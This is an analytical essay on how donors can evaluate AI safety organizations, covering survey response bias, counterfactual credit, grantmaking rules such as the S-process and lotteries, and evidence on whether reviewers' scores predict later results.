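Satisfied users are more likely to reply to surveys. Generation, a job-training charity, gets answers from at least 93 percent of the graduates it contacts in the first year after a program, but only about 55 percent after two to five years. Generation's *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* reports that graduates without work are somewhat less likely to respond. This tracking makes up less than 1 percent of the charity's cost per learner, so AI safety programs could probably afford to seek more replies than they do.

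A percentage can also hide how few people answered. MATS reported that 61 percent of scholars from a 2024 extension program were working full time on AI safety about five months later. That was 11 of the 18 people it followed up, so one different answer would change the figure by more than five points.

Organizations usually choose whom to survey, and those people often have reasons to answer favorably. An alumnus may still need a mentor's reference. Some respondents to Coefficient Giving's survey probably depended on its grants. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but nobody can check an anonymous respondent's claim that the work changed a decision. A donor can avoid this problem by paying an outsider to survey a random sample from the full list of users, check their claims and keep their names confidential.

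Of the programs in Thomas-Walters's audit, only AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp to enter the field. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thought the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. If he is right, better-funded programs will have little reason to do the same unless donors ask.

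### What users would have done otherwise

To claim credit for a change, an organization has to know what would have happened without its work. Most organizations ask their users, who give a self-reported counterfactual. In an earlier MATS alumni survey with a 46 percent response rate, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure combines both answers, so a respondent who meant a 20 percent chance counts the same as one who meant 90 percent.

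Asking people what they would have done instead is more informative. MATS found that 24 percent of its winter 2023–24 scholars might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21 percent might have taken a tech job outside alignment. MATS may have made the first group better researchers and brought the second group into the field.

Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered alignment research anyway. That may be right, but people also give up money for things that help them a lot, so the answer is consistent with the program being very valuable.

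Comparing users with similar people who didn't take part is a better test. Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) surveyed people before a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia and again six months later, along with a group who hadn't attended. It found no effect on behavior. Yet 12 percent of the people in Coefficient Giving's survey had listed conferences in the same series, or larger related ones, among their four main influences.

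Both results could be right. The team behind these conferences thinks much of the value comes from a few attendees who find a new job or collaborator, and a comparison of averages could easily miss those benefits. The study was also small, and its two groups already differed before the conference. One commenter calculated that with 40 people in one group and 38 in the other, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly the size observed. It would have needed around 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance.

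Training programs have a better comparison group because they score their applicants and reject most of them. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, 18 months after the decision. Public sources such as LinkedIn show who works in AI safety, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second are working full time on AI safety. The program then adds roughly 20 careers for every 100 places it gives to applicants near the cutoff, even if most of its alumni say they owe their careers to it. Most programs are too small to measure this alone, so they would have to pool their data.

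Someone who works with ML4Good objected that a typical course exists mainly for its three best participants, and that none of the applicants who narrowly missed a place are as good as them. In reply to a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants would probably have entered the field anyway. This is plausible for getting a job but less plausible for founding an organization. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research when he joined MATS, and he says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he later founded, would not exist without the program.

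Even a real career change adds little if an equally good candidate would have taken the job. Participants can't know this, but employers might. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if this person had not applied.

### When several organizations claim the same change

Before MATS, someone had given Hobbhahn a book about superintelligence in his first week at university, and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for some of his early research. MATS, the fund and the person who gave him the book could each count Apollo as a success. Double claiming is when several organizations each count the same change in full.

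The 25 most common influences in Coefficient Giving's survey received 426 mentions from 329 people. If each influence were credited with a whole career for every mention, the total would exceed the number of people by at least 97.

Evidence can spread in a similar way. 80,000 Hours came second in the survey, and its page *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the result as a reason to think that field-building works. A donor who reads both pages has still seen evidence from only one survey.

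Two organizations may each be right to claim credit for the same change. If the change needed both a grant and a training program, removing either would have prevented it, so a donor to either one made a difference. But a donor who compares the field's total results with its total cost has to count the change only once, for example by giving each organization half the credit. In other cases, either a course or a conference would have been enough, so removing one would have changed nothing, though removing both would have prevented the change. A donor can tell these cases apart by asking the user, "If you had gone to the conference but not taken the course, would this still have happened?"

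### Which question to ask

| Form | Sample wording | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | "How useful was the database, out of 10?" | Whether users like it | A pleasant read and a changed law can both score 9 |
| Named decision | "Which decision in the past year came out differently because of the database, and who else took part in it?" | A claim that someone can check | It misses gradual influence on how people think |
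| Payment or sacrifice | "How much of your own budget would you give up to keep access for a year?" | How strongly users value it | Rich users can offer more |
| Alternative | "What would you have used instead, and would you have decided the same thing?" | How easily users could replace it | Users have to guess |

Actual payments are better evidence than hypothetical ones. Epoch reported 13 commissioned research projects and consultations in 2025 for clients that included AI companies, public bodies and investors. Those clients valued the work, but an investor may pay well for research that doesn't reduce risk.

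Users may also find it hard to estimate how much time they have saved. METR (2026) noted that it is difficult to tell how much surveys overstate the speed gains from AI tools, and recommended defining the measure carefully. Asking users "How many hours did your last report take, and which parts would have taken longer without the database?" gives a donor more to check than asking "Does it save you time?"

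For most organizations, the best choice is to ask for a named decision and then for the alternative.

### From "80% found it useful" to changed decisions

Suppose Linden, an invented group that publishes data on AI chips and spends $1 million a year, emails a survey to 250 users. Of the 100 who reply, 80 tick "useful", and Linden reports that 80 percent of its users found its work useful. A donor then pays an outsider to follow up with those 80 people.

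| Step | Result | Decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a decision that changed in the past year | 30 of the 80 people name one | 30 |
| Merge reports of the same decision by different colleagues | 6 are duplicates | 24 |
| Look for a document or a second person to confirm that the data played a part | 6 fail | 18 |
| Remove decisions where another source would have led to the same choice | 6 go | 12 |
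| Ask a second participant how likely each decision was to go the other way without the data | The average is 50 percent | 6 |
| Share the credit | 4 of the 12 also needed another group's work, so each counts half | 5 |

The last two rows come from one calculation, which assumes that the 50 percent average applies equally to the shared decisions and the others:

> 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5

The 150 people who didn't reply may have changed some decisions too. If none of them did, the total stays at 5. If they did so at half the rate of those who replied, they add 150 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 3.75, for a total of about 9. Linden can therefore defend a claim of about five changed decisions, and perhaps nine. With five, the cost is $200,000 per changed decision. The headline figure implies 200 satisfied users at $5,000 each, if the people who didn't reply were just as pleased. Both are average costs,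 so neither shows what another dollar would achieve.

The 50 percent is the least certain number in the table. If it were 25 percent, the total would fall to 2.5 decisions, and each would cost $400,000.

Changing a decision can also make it worse, and some decisions matter far more than others. The donor could describe the 12 decisions to two or three policy experts, without mentioning Linden, and ask which were improvements and how much each mattered. If one was a rule on exporting AI chips and the other 11 were about which chart to put in a presentation, the donor should judge Linden almost entirely on the rule.

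## Turning ratings into funding decisions

A donor needs a rule for turning ratings into grants. Two donors using the same ratings can fund different organizations if one goes by the average rating and the other looks for enthusiasm among the raters.

### The same scores under four rules

The six raters who scored Hazel, Maple and Rowan twice provide a small example. This table averages each rater's two scores:

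| Rater | Hazel | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose each organization wants $300,000 and the donor has $600,000. The donor funds the top two and splits the money if there is a tie. The number in brackets is the score each rule uses.

| Rule | Hazel | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
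| Mean | $300,000 (7) | $150,000 (5) | $150,000 (5) |
| Median | $300,000 (7) | $150,000 (5) | $150,000 (5) |
| Minimum score | $300,000 (5) | $0 (2) | $300,000 (4) |
| Champions (highest score) | $300,000 (9) | $300,000 (8) | $0 (6) |

Hazel gets its money under every rule, so the donor can fund it without choosing a rule. The minimum rule then picks Rowan, which sent a vague two-page plan and received no rating above 6. The champions rule picks Maple, because D thinks highly of it.

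The mean and median agree here, but they respond differently when a rating changes. If F had given Hazel 0 instead of 5, its mean would have dropped from 7 to 6.2 and its median would have stayed at 7. The median therefore protects better against one hostile or careless rater, but it is less stable when a panel splits into camps. If someone who gave Maple a 7 had taken C's place, Maple's mean would have risen from 5 to 5.8, but its median would have jumped to 6.5.

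If the donor had used only the first round of scores, Rowan would have had a champion too, because D gave it an 8, but six weeks later D gave it a 4. The highest score on a panel is often partly due to luck, so a donor who relies on champions should ask them to rate their favorites again.

The number of raters also matters, because the champions rule unfairly favors labs with more raters and the minimum rule unfairly penalizes them. If scores for a lab follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of six scores will average about 2.5 points above the mean, and the highest of three only about 1.7.

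### Averaging budgets and adding up scores

Open Philanthropy used averaging to set some of its largest grants to groups in the effective altruism community. Its staff had found it hard to judge how big these grants should be, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019). They also felt they weren't overseeing the groups closely enough, given how much of their funding came from one place. So a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisors took over from the single program officer who would normally have recommended each grant. It worked in four steps:

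1. Members read material from the organizations.
2. They met to discuss it, including how much more money each organization could use.
3. Each member divided a fixed budget among the organizations, with the option of saving some for later.
4. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' figures to get the grants.

Averaging budgets gives unusual projects a better chance of funding than averaging scores does. If one of five members wants to give a lab $1 million and the other four want to give it nothing, the lab gets $200,000. If the five had scored the lab out of 10 and funded only labs with high average scores, it would probably have got nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to allow for individual judgment.

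The method rewards exaggeration. Suppose a member thinks a lab should get $1 million and expects the other four to vote for $500,000 each. By voting for $3 million, that member can bring the average to $1 million. A small group of people who trust one another may vote honestly anyway, but a panel of strangers might not.

In February 2019, the committee's combined judgments set the size of a two-year grant to MIRI. An addition that November brought the total to $2,652,500 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against the grant had changed little. An outsider can't tell from the total whether the members agreed, because several moderate votes could produce the same average as a couple of very large ones. The committee ended in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's regular grantmaking teams replaced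 it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) added up scores instead. In one 2019 round, the managers and two advisors each scored every application from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls about every application that at least one person liked. They also checked references, spoke to some applicants and changed many of their scores. Almost every successful application ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters and a total above 3.

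A scale that runs below zero lets raters distinguish a project that would do nothing from one that would do harm. But an abstention adds nothing to the total, just like a neutral score, so an application could miss out because the people who knew it best had to abstain. Dividing the total by the number of people who voted would fix this, though a grant might then depend on one or two opinions.

Some managers also disliked the results because they were funding projects that everyone found vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Partway through the round, the managers switched to a method with two pots of money. Each manager proposed grants worth 15 percent of the budget, which went ahead largely at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also proposed grants worth 45 percent, and the group added up these proposals until the money ran out.

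The new method added one grant and dropped another, and the list was otherwise roughly the same. This suggests that the choice of rule matters less than people expect, but the evidence is weak because the same managers had already spent weeks discussing the applications and moving their scores closer together.

The complaint about vaguely good projects is partly about the rating scale. Suppose five of six raters think an unusual project is worthless and the sixth thinks it is worth 100 times as much as a safe one. On a 10-point scale, the unusual project might get five 1s and one 10, for an average of 2.5, while the safe project gets a 6 from everyone. If the raters estimated value directly, with the safe project worth 1, the unusual project would average 100 / 6, or about 17, and rank far above the safe one. Averaging value estimates can favor bold projects, perhaps too much, since one wildly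 optimistic rater can outweigh everyone else.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process ("S" stands for "simulation") deliberately favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them find acceptable, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the process.

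Recommenders draw a curve for each organization, rather than giving it a single score, to show how much good the next dollar would do there depending on how much money the organization already has. In the app's simplest form, a Recommender enters the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money would be useless, and can then bend the line between them. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, and these determine how much money each one directs. Everyone adjusts their curves over a series of meetings. The algorithm then lets the Recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever organization they value most at that point. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* adds that funders always have the final say.

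Suppose a Recommender called Ana has $300,000 to direct. She values the first dollar for an invented group called Cypress at 10 points, falling steadily to 0 at $400,000. She values the first dollar for another invented group, Spruce, at 5 points, falling steadily to 0 at $200,000. Her first $200,000 goes to Cypress, because until then its next dollar is worth more to her than Spruce's first. After that, the next dollar is worth the same to her at either group, so the algorithm splits her last $100,000 evenly. Cypress gets $250,000 and Spruce gets $50,000.

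Then a second Recommender, Ben, joins with $100,000. He thinks Cypress is worthless and gives everything to Spruce. Once Spruce has that $100,000, Ana values its next dollar at only 2.5 points, so her whole $300,000 now goes to Cypress. Ben has added $100,000 to the round, but Spruce gets only $50,000 more than before, and the other $50,000 has in effect gone to Cypress.

Generous scorers have no advantage in this system. If Ana doubled every value she entered, her money would go to the same places, because the algorithm compares her values only with one another. But applicants gain by claiming they could use more money. If Cypress convinced Ana that it could use up to $800,000, its 300,000th dollar would still be worth 6.25 points to her, and Spruce would get nothing from her even without Ben.

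The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results allow a comparison between champions and averaging. Alongside its twelve human Recommenders, the fund created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million according to the average of everyone's curves. The research group FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this average. MIRI got none of its $1,607,000 from the average, and $1,561,000 from the three-person Freedom Track.

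MIRI therefore looks like a group that would get money from champions but not from averaging, though it may have received nothing under averaging because the Freedom Track had already met most of its needs, just as Ben's money made Spruce less attractive to Ana. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI, which left fewer people on that track who could support it. And $1,392,000 of MIRI's money was a pledge to match outside donations, so it still depended on other donors giving.

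A single track supplied all the money for about a third of the recommendations on SFF's list. Some of those groups might have found support elsewhere if that track had not funded them, but many would probably have lost funding under a rule that required broad agreement.

### Enthusiasts and vetoes

A champions rule suits a donor who expects a few grants to do most of the good. The people who see the value of an unusual idea early may be a small minority, and a majority vote would stop them from acting on it. But a champion may be wrong or a friend of the founder.

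Requiring a second enthusiastic rater is a simple safeguard. Suppose each of six independent raters has a 30 percent chance of loving a very good but unusual project and a 10 percent chance of loving a bad one.

| Enthusiasts required | Chance of funding the good project | Chance of funding the bad project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 47% |
| Two | 58% | 11% |

Requiring a second enthusiast cuts the chance of funding the bad project by about three-quarters and the chance of funding the good one by about a third. That is worthwhile if bad projects are common or could do harm. If a bad project would only waste a small grant, the donor may do better to require just one enthusiast. Requiring two is also a weaker safeguard if they are close colleagues or learned about the project from the same person.

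Vetoes protect against harmful projects. If each of six raters has an even chance of noticing that a project is harmful, at least one will notice 98 percent of the time. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, vetoes will block 47 percent of good projects. This problem is worst for new ideas, since raters have had less time to learn which worries about them are mistaken.

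The minimum rule is a poor form of veto because it treats every low score as an objection. C gave Maple a 2 because Maple's research would come too late to help if transformative AI arrived by 2030. That is a reason for C not to fund Maple, but it doesn't show that anyone else's money would cause harm. A donor should accept a veto only from a rater who names a specific harm in writing, so that someone can check how likely it is.

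The LTFF's second method is a sensible model for a small panel. A donor could distribute most of the money by averaging the ratings and set aside about 15 percent for projects that one or two raters strongly favor, subject to vetoes for specific harms. If one of these projects fails, the donor loses only a small part of the budget.

### Drawing lots between near-ties

Donors sometimes can't tell from the scores which of the last few candidates is best. When two organizations differ in merit by half a standard deviation, a panel of three may pick the better one only 62 percent of the time. Tossing a coin instead would then lower the merit of the chosen organization by only 0.06 standard deviations on average.

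In return, the donor saves the hours raters would have spent arguing over the last place, when reputation and friendship can easily decide the outcome. The losing organization can honestly tell other donors that it lost a draw. A lottery also creates a fair comparison, because winners and losers differ only by chance. If a donor drew lots among enough similar training programs, comparing the winners' later results with the losers' would show what the money achieved.

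Some science funders already award grants partly by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual medical research. A panel removes applications that don't meet its standard, and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation ranks its applications, but since 2021 it has been able to draw lots among those too close to the funding cutoff to separate.

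*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of people who had applied for Explorer Grants. Of the 126 who answered, 63 percent accepted a lottery for those grants and 25 percent opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40 percent accepted a lottery and 37 percent opposed it. Applicants who had won funding were more favorable. The survey shows that many researchers accept a lottery, but it doesn't show that the lottery funded better research.

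The Swiss approach suits most donors better, because it uses the ratings wherever they are informative. A donor should also check whether organizations with the same average are really tied. Maple and Rowan have the same average, but Maple's depends on when transformative AI arrives, so a donor with a view on the timing should take it into account. Donors can also split the money between tied organizations, unless half a grant would be too small to pay for anything useful.

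### How the largest funders decide now

Coefficient Giving no longer uses the committee's method. Its grant investigators look into organizations and make recommendations, which other staff then approve, so the outcome depends heavily on who investigates. This is close to a champions rule, except that the approvers can reject a recommendation.

Some of Coefficient Giving's other teams compare grants with a fixed bar. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a Coefficient Giving writer who explains that the global health and wellbeing teams require each dollar to produce 1,000 "CG dollars" of benefit. At that bar, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing a costly US shipping law ten years early. A fixed bar lets a funder keep its money when no grant is good enough, which a ranking can't do. But applying the bar requires an estimate of benefit per dollar, which a panel's scores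 out of 10 don't provide.

The UK AI Security Institute screened proposals for its Alignment Project in stages, so an unusual proposal had to pass the first screening before an enthusiastic reviewer could help it.

The first filter at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much easier to pass if one person likes the application. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a small early award called a Speculation Grant. According to SFF, about 40 people can approve these grants from their own budgets, which total roughly $20 million. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its main round and three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

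The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a Recommender four times, still thinks well of the S-process but describes it as under a lot of strain. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) reports that more than 200 applications remained in 2026 after the first filter. Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, including meetings, which is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He also found it hard to combine many conflicting considerations into one number, the value of the next dollar.

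The new platform Lightcone Commons uses the same process but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas. Fewer people should then read each application, but more carefully. The platform is open to many funders, who can see the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit money. They can then follow particular evaluators, choose organizations themselves or do both. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in that round.

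A formal process also has a social advantage. Zvi (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after his money. He also warns against judging organizations only by what one more dollar would do. A group that leaves its best project unfunded will look like a better use of the next dollar than one that funded its best project first. Donors who judge strictly this way will encourage organizations to put their most valuable work at risk.

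Donors who copy these funders may be relying on grants that received little investigation. In 2019, Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had looked into the committee's grantees more deeply than it had. Mowshowitz said that in his work for SFF in 2024 and 2025, he put in well over the required hours but couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. SFF publishes figures to the nearest thousand dollars, which makes the judgments behind them look far more precise than they were.

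## Deciding how much weight a rating deserves

Donors who rely on other people's ratings assume that highly rated organizations will achieve more than poorly rated ones. Nobody can check this by measuring how much each organization has reduced the risk from AI. But researchers have compared reviewers' scores with the later results of medical grants and machine learning papers, and a few funders have checked how their own grants turned out.

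### Two analyses of the same NIH grants

In 2015, Danielle Li, who had also studied bias on NIH committees, and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Grants that scored one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse produced about 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's past publications, grants and institution. The reviewers had apparently found information in the applications that a résumé couldn't have given them.

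Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in results. If NIH had used the scores to pick half of these grants, it would have picked 58 percent of those that went on to rank in the top half for citations, compared with 50 percent if it had picked at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

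The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues also found that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants that scored 5 would average about 96 more citations than grants that scored 15. That average difference is large, but citations vary far more between individual grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's data. An agency that funds thousands of grants can benefit from a small edge on each one, but that edge is very little help to a donor choosing between two good organizations.

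Dropping the worse scores also lowers the correlation through range restriction, but comparing only the better-scored grants is a fair test for a funder whose candidates are all strong. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year of each grant. Recent papers get more citations and recent grants tend to have better scores, which could create a correlation even if the scores were uninformative. Li and Agha avoid this problem by comparing grants within a single year. Their study is therefore better evidence that reviewers add information, though Fang and colleagues provide better evidence that this information barely helps to rank strong applications.

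Both studies left out rejected applications. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites Lindner and Nakamura's warning that a correlation among funded grants isn't a valid test of whether scores predict results. Most applications with bad scores weren't funded, so their scores couldn't be checked against results.

### What happened to rejected papers

Machine learning conferences provide a better test, because authors often publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and counted citations seven years later. Quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22 among the rejected papers. The correlation among the accepted papers was 0.05, which could easily be chance. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected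 paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Reviewers that year also said whether each paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, which is low but higher than the correlation for the quality score. Asking reviewers directly about the result one cares about seems to help a little.

Correlations at later conferences are similar. For ICLR 2020, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or retracted papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), which covers accepted papers with at least one citation, reports 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023 and about 0.1 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023.

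Wang used 10,625 rejected ICLR papers to test whether one reviewer's enthusiasm helps predict citations once the average score is known. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers each year by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, those papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. Papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did, after adjusting for the average score, would have done about as well as the random draw.

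This is evidence against the champions rule, but it isn't decisive. Wang could find citations for only about 70 percent of the papers. Wang also compared average results, while donors use champions to find rare successes. And the reviewers didn't have to choose one favorite paper to save from rejection, as a real champion might. Still, a donor shouldn't give a lone high score much weight until the rater has explained it.

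### Why citations are a poor substitute for reduced risk

Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations don't measure whether companies or governments use a piece of research. That use is often the whole purpose of AI safety research. A company could quietly adopt a safeguard from a paper that hardly anyone cites, and a paper that helps companies build more dangerous models could get thousands of citations.

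Reviewers' decisions also affect the citations that researchers later use to judge those decisions. *An Open Review of OpenReview* attributes most of the overall link between scores and citations to the publicity that accepted papers get from the conference. Grants affect citations even more directly, since they pay for the work that later gets cited.

Reviewers are probably worse at predicting how much a paper will reduce risk than how often it will be cited. They see every year which papers their colleagues cite, so they can learn from their wrong guesses about citations, but they never find out which papers prevented a catastrophe.

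### How funders' past judgments turned out

The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the few AI safety funders whose old grants an outsider has checked. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked for public information about grants from two rounds, at least two years after they were made.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
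| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. If the six with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74 percent. Sempere was first inclined to count grantees with no online trace as failures, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

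These results can't show whether the fund's managers were good at choosing. Sempere worked mostly alone from brief searches and didn't follow up rejected applicants, who might have done just as well with the money. Success relative to expectations also depends on how high the expectations were. Some of the outcomes were still far from reduced risk. One grant paid for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change.

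He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. With so few grants, this is only weak evidence, but a donor can check an applicant's experience without asking any raters.

Open Philanthropy has much more data on its own predictions. Its staff often attach forecasts to a proposed grant, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false.

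The forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who only ever said 32 or 68 percent, and whose predicted events happened that often, would score about the same as the staff. Most of the staff's probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened, but the staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. Events they were over 90 percent sure of happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts.

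Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more careful ones might do better. The same person usually made a forecast and later scored it, and the scored forecasts weren't a random sample. They also covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, so some were about commitments to free hens from cages. Some didn't concern results in the world. In one, staff gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. If that came true, it would show that staff can predict an expert's opinion, but not that the opinion is correct.

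GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, has since done a similar check of 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. It considered its score reasonable but thought it had a lot to improve.

Newer reviews of AI safety grants are less systematic. Manifund gives experts budgets to distribute. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson, a new member of Manifund's staff, picked out three successes and called his opinions "low-confidence hot takes". One was a grant of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, a research group that later got $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus's founder said that Manifund's public support had probably helped to secure the later grant, so that grant may not be independent confirmation of Manifund's choice.

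Even a funder that knows what happened may not know whether a grant worked. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for a campaign to change Seattle's voting system. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival proposal that the city council had put forward in response passed. The blogger who runs the grants couldn't say whether this was a success. Several other grantees hadn't sent an update.

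FutureSearch has begun a more promising check by making forecasts for 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money on July 31, 2026. According to *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, FutureSearch considered three donations for each project: nothing, part of the request and the full amount. The forecasts concern specific actions that anyone can check later, such as an AI company documenting its use of a group's tools in an official evaluation of a model. However, each project will end up with only one amount, so nobody will learn what would have happened with the other two. The exercise also leaves out projects whose results don't fit this format, such as community spaces.

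### How far to discount a high score

An organization at the top of a list is probably good, but its raters probably also erred in its favor. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score toward its group's average.

Suppose AI safety organizations average 5 out of 10, and their merit, meaning the score a huge panel would give them, has a standard deviation of 1 point. If one rater's reliability is 0.2, that rater's errors have a variance of 4. The average of three raters then has a reliability of 3/7, or 0.43, and a standard deviation of √(1 + 4/3), or 1.53 points. An organization whose average is two standard deviations above the field's scores about 8.06, which is 3.06 points above average. Multiplying by the reliability removes the part that is probably luck:

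> Expected merit: 3.06 × 3/7 = 1.31 points above average

Merit here still means only what raters would agree on. Suppose perfectly reliable scores had a correlation of 0.3 with real impact. Nobody can measure the actual correlation.

> Expected impact: 1.31 × 0.3 = 0.39 standard deviations above average

If scores follow a bell curve, the organization scores higher than about 98 percent of the field. But its expected impact is higher than that of only about 65 percent, and there is roughly a one in three chance that its impact is below average.

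The next table shows the expected impact of an organization that three raters score two standard deviations above average, for different values of both assumptions. Impact is also in standard deviations above average.

| Reliability of one rater | Correlation with impact of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 1 (no errors) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

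With a correlation of 0.3, replacing the three raters with perfectly reliable ones would raise the expected impact from 0.39 to 0.60. Keeping the original raters but increasing the correlation to 0.5 would raise it slightly more. A donor may therefore gain more by asking a better question, or by finding raters who understand what reduces risk, than by adding raters.

The NeurIPS results give some idea of whether 0.3 is realistic. The scores of rejected papers correlated with citations at 0.22, and two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Dividing 0.22 by √0.55 gives 0.30, a rough estimate of how well error-free scores would have correlated with citations. A donor who thinks experts are much worse at predicting risk reduction than citations should use the first column.

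Shrinkage can change the order of organizations when some had more raters than others, but not when the same panel scored them all. If one rater gives a lab 9 and ten raters give another an average of 7, the first lab's expected merit is 5 + 0.2 × 4, or 5.8, and the second's is 5 + 0.71 × 2, or 6.4. If the organizations had already passed a strict first screening, the donor should shrink their scores toward the average of the shortlist, not of the whole field.

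An expected gain of 0.39 standard deviations can still justify paying for expert ratings. If a donor values one standard deviation of impact at $500,000, choosing this organization over an average one is worth about $195,000, far more than a few days of three experts' time would cost.

### When to trust a rating more or less

Ratings deserve the most weight when they concern a narrow claim that others can check. One reviewer was enough to find the errors in MIRI's proof, because anyone with the right training could check the same lines.

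Raters are also fairly good at spotting incompetence. Fang and colleagues say researchers generally agree that reviewers can tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one, and the results for rejected NeurIPS papers support this. Li and Agha found no sign that NIH scores helped screen out rarely cited research after accounting for applicants' qualifications, but they studied only funded grants, which left out most of the seriously flawed applications. If three raters independently say that a lab doesn't understand its own experiments, a donor should usually believe them.

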